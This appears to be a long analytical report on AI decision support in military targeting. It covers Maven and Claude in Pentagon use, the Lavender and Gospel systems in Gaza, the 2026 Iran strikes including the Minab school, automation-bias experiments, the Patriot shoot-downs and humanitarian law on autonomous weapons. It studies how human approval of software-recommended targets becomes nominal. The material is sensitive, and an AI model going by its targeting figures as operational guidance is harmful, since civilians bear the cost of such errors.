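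Accuracy figures are scarce and old. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises.

Language models came next. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, such models let analysts question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that they made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Much of the public information about these tools comes from such interviews and from Palantir's documents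 and sales demonstrations, so it is more reliable about what the tools are for than about how well they work.

A March 2026 order made Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. By then, Maven had been used in combat for more than eight years.

In the same year, the Pentagon disputed Anthropic's terms of use, which barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use", which would have widened what it could do with the model without altering the model. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic has challenged the declaration in court.

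### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI in Gaza. Most details of how they use it come from unnamed officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Their account, published in +972 Magazine and reprinted in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), has shaped the debate about AI in targeting. Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb "almost automatically", according to +972's reporting as relayed by The Conversation. Lavender, which proposes people as targets, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, according to Fortune's summary. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers, which may have taught the software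 to treat some features of their lives as signs of a militant. A third program, named Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to a family.

The officers described brief checks. One quoted by Longreads (2024) normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

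According to the same sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, the whole list would have included about 3,700 people who were not militants. The list is not a count of people attacked, and the error rate leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified men. Abraham also reports a "permissive policy for casualties". People set that policy, and it would have applied equally to a list that analysts had drawn up by hand, though less often if that list had been much shorter.

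The army replied that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to, because an officer who looks at a name for twenty seconds and approves it has formally made the decision.

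If the officers' account is right, the army in Gaza combined decision support with looser conditions of use. Early in the war it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and most of the people on them were of low importance. Like step 4 of the invented example, both changes could be made by an order, without new software. Both also came near the start of a war, so "gradual" automation need not be slow.

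### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The pace then slowed. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) still found that more targets were hit per day in the opening days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, and about twice as many as in the opening days in Gaza.

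*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies this scale and pace as what was new, since AI had been entering targeting work in several armed forces for nearly a decade. The range of targets had also widened. Maven was first used to look for militants' hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 2026 commanders could use it to list radar stations, missile batteries, communications sites and senior officers, rank them by importance, and produce a new list after each round of damage reports.

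Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift data. According to RTÉ, he said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". There is no public count of how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed and how many it only helped to process. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed.

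Press reports disagree about whether the language model Claude suggested targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. The number of targets struck that day is much better established than the claim that a language model suggested them.

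On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). By September the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, and in late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

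The error was years old. Satellite images from 2013 show the school inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence divided the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The missing connection helped keep the school on a target list, though connecting systems can also take decisions away from people.

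Early reports cleared AI of blame for the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign said that the compound would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that software that could compare old and new images, or just search the internet, might have caught the mistake.

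Later accounts gave the software a larger role. According to The New Arab, CNN's sources said in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials had bypassed them for "expediency". Bloomberg then reported that Maven had used the outdated record and recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's investigation, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), reports that people involved in the Pentagon's review said some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Staff spent minutes on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site.

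These accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. In them, people failed to correct the record, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation without finding the mistake. But all the accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is difficult for anyone without privileged access to establish what part AI played in a particular use of force. Nobody has reported that the software ordered or carried out the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He was giving an opinion rather than reporting on the inquiry, but every published account is consistent with that view.

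Palantir has denied that its software was at fault and said it is not responsible for the underlying data. Erfan (2026) reports this denial in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an account of the Bloomberg investigation from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. By the same account, Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors "that human review missed". This function might have saved the school, but it also moves part of the checking to the software whose recommendations staff had reportedly trusted too much.

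## When human approval is a real decision

At Minab, people reportedly approved a school as a target after software had recommended it. People usually defend decision-support software on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that this presumption leads people to treat such mistakes as non-critical. The presumption holds only if the approver would have refused a bad target, and pressing "approve" doesn't show that they would have. To make a real decision, the approver needs evidence, competence, time, authority to refuse, and a workplace where people do sometimes refuse.

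### What the approver needs

Like the sergeant who saw only a red symbol, an officer who sees only a building's grid reference and a score of 92 out of 100 can decide whether to trust the software but cannot judge the target. To judge the target, she needs the video, intercepted calls and reports behind the score, their dates, and any contrary evidence. She also needs a source the software did not use. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a commentary on a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, recommends systems that let users check the output against other information. The ICRC thinks relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law.

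Competence means knowing both the target and the program. An analyst who knows that the software confuses water tankers with fuel tankers will check a tanker more carefully. The ICRC notes that programs built by machine learning tend to fail in ways that tests did not anticipate, so their weaknesses are hard to learn. An update may also remove weaknesses that staff know about and introduce new ones.

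Formal authority to refuse a target has little effect if refusing takes much more work than approving. If approval takes one key press and refusal takes a written justification and a call to a colonel, busy officers will approve. The authority also has little effect if a refused target goes to other reviewers until one accepts it.

An officer may have all this and still never refuse. A brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets felt less sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. Those orders came from people, so the finding applies only indirectly to software. The finding matters most where a commander has told staff to adopt the software's list, because refusing a target then means disobeying the commander.

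Reviewers' refusal rate is informative only alongside the software's error rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers refuse ten. Even if all ten refusals are correct, the reviewers have approved 90 wrong recommendations. If the software were nearly perfect, the same ten refusals might be too many. A force could test its reviewers by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many they catch.

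### How much time each target gets

Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 seconds a day between them.

**Review time with ten reviewers, and the staff needed to keep it at 48 minutes**

| Targets per day | Time per target | Reviewers needed for 48 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
| 10,000 | about 29 seconds | 1,000 |

These times are upper limits because they assume that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or waits for a video to load. If two people check each target independently, each can spend only half as long on it.

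Reviewers do not have to divide their time equally. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are tanks in open desert that take a minute each. Those reviews take 15 hours and leave 39 minutes for each of the other 100 targets. But somebody has to sort the easy targets from the hard ones first. If the software does the sorting, a school it mislabels as a barracks may get the one-minute check.

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, and staff had probably examined many of them long before, so 4.8 minutes is not an estimate of the actual review time. The 20 seconds that one officer reported for Gaza would be less than even the bottom row allows. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong and that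 the results reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

More time helps only if people use it to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of civilians using AI agents, found that people under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced its output, and that the amount of interaction was not by itself evidence of effective oversight. Likewise, a log of an officer spending five minutes on a file is not enough evidence that she checked it.

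### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something that the machine didn't flag, such as the family camping beside a launcher in the invented example.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment with a military theme, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

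People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

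In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These rates understate the problem because the advice was right in about half of the rounds. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

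Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure looks unreliable because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have had about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, almost exactly the number counted.

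The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the civilians. The civilians did little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

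*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports another pair of experiments, which simulated decisions about killing. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians with advice from a robot. They reversed their own identifications when the robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. They trusted the most human-like virtual robot slightly more than the least human-like one.

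Such results are hard to apply to a targeting cell. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A trained targeting officer may therefore do better than the public did with the aircraft.

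Other differences could make real officers more likely than the participants to accept bad advice. The participants had the relevant evidence in front of them, and no commander was waiting for an answer. The advice was also wrong half the time, whereas a system in service should be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. So officers may check least carefully after a long run of good recommendations. The experiments show that automation bias occurs in military-style tasks, but their percentages cannot be used to predict how many bad targets an officer would approve.

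### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to identify it as friend or foe and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

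The crew had authority to hold fire but little basis for doing so. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent because they covered many models from around the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

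US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be true, because a crew can follow every procedure and still have no real chance to discover that the computer is wrong.

Commanders then added a second check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Later in the invasion, radar interference caused a false ballistic missile to appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a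 US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and studied the accidents for the army. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unfair. Hawley had warned about the dangers of automatic operation in a 1992 paper, but after the 1991 Gulf War the army reduced its crews' training and experience. He writes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience officials would say they had met the requirement when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

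The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board said the largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but not a conflict with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

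Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for the same pattern more widely. They catalogued automated functions in 28 air defence systems and examined the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. As machines took over more tasks, operators changed from active controllers into supervisors, with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator might do almost nothing for hours, lose concentration, and then have seconds to find an error in a process she no longer carried out. Bode and Watts conclude that operators must understand how the system selects targets and what is happening around them, and be able to scrutinise its choices and abort an attack.

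The study was published with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and supports a new treaty. It examines failures, so it cannot show how often supervision works. But it shows that a military can keep an operator at the controls, with the power to stop an attack, while gradually taking away what she needs to use that power well.

### Human error and the remedies for over-reliance

One of the airliners in that study was Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If they had trusted the computer, the passengers would have lived. Dorsey, who is mostly critical of decision support, accepts that it can help protect civilians. Hawley also accepts that a crew facing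 many ballistic missiles at once needs a highly automatic system because people cannot keep up.

Constant suspicion of software is therefore a poor remedy. A reviewer who dismisses a correct warning that a family is in a building can do as much harm as one who accepts a false report that it is empty. Reviewers need to know when to trust the software, and the evidence on how to help them do this is mixed.

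Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are encouraging, although the cadets had other advantages that could also account for them. After 2003 the army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but according to Hawley it did not make the training much longer. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2013 that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The army had also moved many of the test unit's experienced operators elsewhere before the test. After testing a later version of the system, DOT&E again found the training inadequate.

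Designers can also make the software show its reasons or its uncertainty, but reasons may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams with explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. Similarly, a fluent explanation of why a house is a command post could make an officer more confident without making her better informed.

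West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained people pay attention to such labels, but the experiment does not show that labels improve decisions, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often.

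Another approach forces people to stop and think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions, and *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes them as deliberate friction. One version makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This is useful but not sufficient, because participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. The standby order in Iraq was also a form of friction, and it failed because the officer misunderstood what his next order would do.

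Human checks may work better if the person checking doesn't see the software's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people more accurate when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the AI's answers, did not produce this imbalance. A targeting cell could apply this by asking an analyst how many people are in a courtyard without telling her that the software has marked the house as a headquarters. The study's tasks were not military, so the method would need to be tested on targeting staff.

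Independent checks take time, and so do most of the other remedies. The ICRC notes that US Army guidance already recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down, to reduce civilian casualties. Slowing down can be a military disadvantage, however. After a Patriot battery shot down the F-18 in Iraq, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

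## Distinguishing lawful targets from protected people and objects

A reviewer with the time and authority to refuse a target still needs to know what would make attacking it unlawful. A clear photograph is sometimes nearly enough to decide, but in other cases the answer depends on what a vehicle is carrying or what a person intends, which is much harder for software to detect.

### Objects

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, use or purpose. Nature is the simplest of these and covers tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives examples of the others: a hill may qualify by its location, a hotel by its use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, if enemy forces are about to cross it.

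A tank suits a target profile because a sensor can detect most of the features that make it a lawful target. Few civilians drive vehicles with tracks and a gun turret, and a tank that is a military objective when a commander activates a weapon will probably still be one an hour later. A requisitioned bus is a lawful target because of the soldiers aboard, but a profile of the bus would leave them out.

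The ICRC therefore argues that autonomous weapons should engage only targets whose legal classification is unlikely to change between activation and strike, which in practice means military objectives by nature. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that looks for the sonar signature of a particular submarine, but a fleeing family's truck could easily trigger the munition over the town. Even a tank may be a burnt-out wreck, or its crew may have climbed out to surrender, so a good target profile reduces the risk of an unlawful strike but does not remove it.

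Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares two Israeli weapons that use different kinds of target profile. The Harpy circles an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy abandons the attack. The radar signal it uses to identify a target is also what defines the target category.

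The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, matches camera images to features it has learned from examples. An operator normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari considers a similar weapon that searches an area by itself for several types of military vehicle. Its reliability would depend on how closely the learned features match the legally relevant ones. If it had learned to associate launchers with camouflage netting, for example, it might misidentify a farmer's netting as a launcher.

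### People

Members of the enemy's armed forces are generally lawful targets because of their status. Civilians can be targeted only because of their conduct. A uniform is some evidence of status, but conduct often can't be judged from appearance. The ICRC describes a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. His movements might look the same on camera whatever his purpose, but he remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for his own gain. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so.

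Soldiers also have no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look similar to a sensor as one preparing to shoulder a rifle. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to get medical help. Any of these soldiers can become protected within seconds, after a commander has activated the weapon.

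The ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may, depending on the circumstances, break the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). It considers the risk greatest when these weapons are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because many of the people struck could already be hors de combat.

Some armed forces use indirect indicators to identify fighters. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some states accept sex, age, height and gait as evidence, and some presume that anyone in a defined area of heavy fighting is a lawful target. Sari cites authority against relying on such indicators alone. In 2009 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment. Under the US Law of War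 Manual, being a male of military age is not a sufficient basis for attack without further evidence.

### One activation and many strikes

A commander who activates a weapon that can strike ten times makes one decision before she knows what any of the targets will be. Her legal duties apply to each "attack", so it matters whether she has launched one attack or ten. Article 49 does not specify when an attack begins or ends.

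The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates the difficulty of counting attacks with an example by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon, a commander activates a system that fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At three o'clock, she activates it again against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. She has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts as an attack, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does.

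Kwik himself counts five attacks, because he groups strikes that are close together in time and space. Presumably the platoon counts as one attack and the tanks on separate routes as four. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), he argues that counting every shot as a separate attack would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, while counting every activation as a single attack would allow extensive autonomous activity. The advocacy group Article 36 (2015) also accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but insisted that it "must be bounded in time and space". Article 51 of the Protocol already sets one such limit by forbidding a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective.

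The ICRC reads the law more strictly, treating each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so. It also points to the treaty rules on landmines, which apply several of the usual restrictions on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this reading, the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, which is why the ICRC demands strict limits.

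The United States told the Geneva talks in 2019 that firing a weapon might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating it might not be an attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that an attack starts when the weapon directly endangers someone. That could be when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects one. A later starting point is easier to defend for a weapon that flies a long way before it begins to search.

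Sari objects to treating activation as the decisive moment for the legal assessment. He argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will strike, and at activation nobody knows which one that will be. If only people may make the assessment, and they cannot complete it before activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a view that neither the ICRC nor most states hold. Sari concludes that a machine may perform part of the assessment if it can do so to the standard the law requires of people.

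The ICRC could reply that a commander can know that any missile flying at her ship is a lawful target without knowing which missile will come. This works for the ship's gun, but not for the munition searching for trucks over a town, because she cannot be sure that every truck that fits the target profile will be military.

### Doubt and probability scores

Under Article 50, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

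Governments differ over how much doubt should prevent an attack. Sari compares their military manuals:

- The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial".
- Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, and excludes attacks based on "mere speculation".

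The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol would require attackers to seek more information even when they have only slight doubt, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic. The United States long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, but a 2023 revision of its manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, recalls that its authors had argued for a presumption while accepting that it "might be difficult to articulate precisely how much doubt is too much".

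Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty. Sari agrees, and thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. An officer whose troops are under fire from a window may have to act on less evidence than one considering an attack on a suspected courier asleep at home.

Commanders already act on uncertain estimates, so a probability may be able to satisfy a presumption of civilian status. Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that certainty about a target's identity almost always rests on intelligence analysis. Sari argues that a system gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances. Sari also cites the opposing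 view of the legal scholar Damian Copeland, who thinks that words such as "doubt" in the Protocol refer to human thought, so a state may require people to apply these rules.

A program's score can support a commander's judgement, but it is easy to misread. A score of 92 out of 100 means a 92 percent chance that the person is a fighter only if tests on similar people have confirmed it. The score also leaves out anything missing from the program's data, such as a neighbour's knowledge that the person is a paramedic. A fixed cut-off requires the same confidence for a courier as for a gunman in a window unless someone changes it.

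A program can also correctly classify 99 percent of civilians and still produce a list with many civilians on it. Suppose 5,000 of a city's 100,000 men are fighters, all assumed for simplicity to be lawful targets, and the other 95,000 are civilians. If software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians, its list will contain 4,500 fighters and 950 civilians, so about 17 percent of the men on it will be civilians. The share is this high because civilian men outnumber fighters nineteen to one.

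**Invented example: civilians among the men the software flags**

| Situation | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,500 | 950 | 17% |
| Reviewers reject a tenth of the false flags | 4,500 | 855 | 16% |
| Reviewers reject half of the false flags | 4,500 | 475 | 10% |
| No review, but only 1,000 of the 100,000 men are fighters | 900 | 990 | 52% |

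The table assumes that reviewers never reject a real fighter. Even so, a weak review hardly changes the list. Officers who used Lavender in Gaza reportedly checked little more than whether the target was male, a check that would remove nobody from this list.

In the last row, the software is just as good at recognising fighters and civilians, but there are fewer fighters. A commander who moves it from a city full of fighters to a quieter one may get a list with a much higher proportion of civilians, even though the software hasn't changed. The same happens if she keeps using it after fighters leave or die.

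With no other evidence, a man on the original list has an 83 percent chance of being a fighter. That would satisfy Norway's standard, but it is doubtful whether it meets the French and Spanish standard of reasonable certainty. In the quieter city his chance is 48 percent, which does not satisfy even Norway's standard.

### Indiscriminate weapons, indiscriminate attacks and errors

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are by their nature liable to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

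A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it has one of the last two defects in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Armed forces may not use such a weapon at all. An attack with an otherwise lawful weapon can also be indiscriminate. For example, a commander might lawfully activate a weapon that searches for and attacks troop carriers if the area is empty desert. The ICRC would regard activating the same weapon as an indiscriminate attack if she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or if she did not know what else might trigger it.

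The ICRC considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It calls activating such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". It is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation and complex swarms whose combined behaviour is hard to foresee. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) found broad agreement that unpredictability makes compliance harder, but not on whether it is enough reason to prohibit a design, since a weapon's predictability often depends on where a force uses it.

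Lawyers disagree over what makes a military objective "specific". Some accept a class of targets, such as all enemy tanks of one type in a valley. Others argue that, for autonomous weapons, the objective must be one particular target. Under the narrower reading, it is difficult to see how a commander could lawfully use a weapon that chooses among several tanks.

None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military. The United Kingdom called this unrealistic, and the states settled on a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. That wording leaves room for reasonable mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily make an error rate known in advance acceptable.

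Suppose a commander approves 40 names from the unreviewed list. She should expect about seven to be civilians, but she doesn't know which. The proportionality rule doesn't excuse those deaths, because it concerns civilians harmed incidentally in an attack on a lawful target, and these civilians would be the targets. She would have to justify each strike with the evidence about the man targeted. If the software's flag is the only evidence, she would find it hard to justify bombing a low-ranking suspect at home when her staff had days to find out more.

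### Whether better sensors would help

The ICRC wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A target profile would have to account for surrender, wounds, direct participation in hostilities and everything else that indicates whether someone is protected, and the ICRC does not think these can be reduced to a formula.

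Supporters of the technology point out that people also make these mistakes. Russia has said at the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons reduce the risk of accidental attacks on civilians because they remove errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. An uncrewed drone can also observe for longer before firing, since the delay puts no pilot at risk. Sari cites the legal scholar Diego Mauri's view that the argument from context is an objection to current technology, and that advances in machine learning may overcome it.

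Better sensors would help with what can be observed. At night, a thermal camera may show that a soldier has stopped moving when a frightened infantryman would see only a shape. The camera would not show why a civilian was stealing weapons, but a human observer might not know either. People and machines should be compared by the mistakes they make in the same conditions, and there is little public evidence for this comparison. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) notes that the claimed gains in precision depend on machine-learning algorithms that classify what they detect, and argues that regulators should concentrate on those algorithms instead of the results of their use.

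Surrender is probably the ICRC's strongest example. Soldiers improvise signs of surrender for whoever is in front of them, and their meaning often depends on what has just happened between the two sides. A designer could make a weapon hold fire at any gesture that might signal surrender, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to make such gestures and keep fighting.

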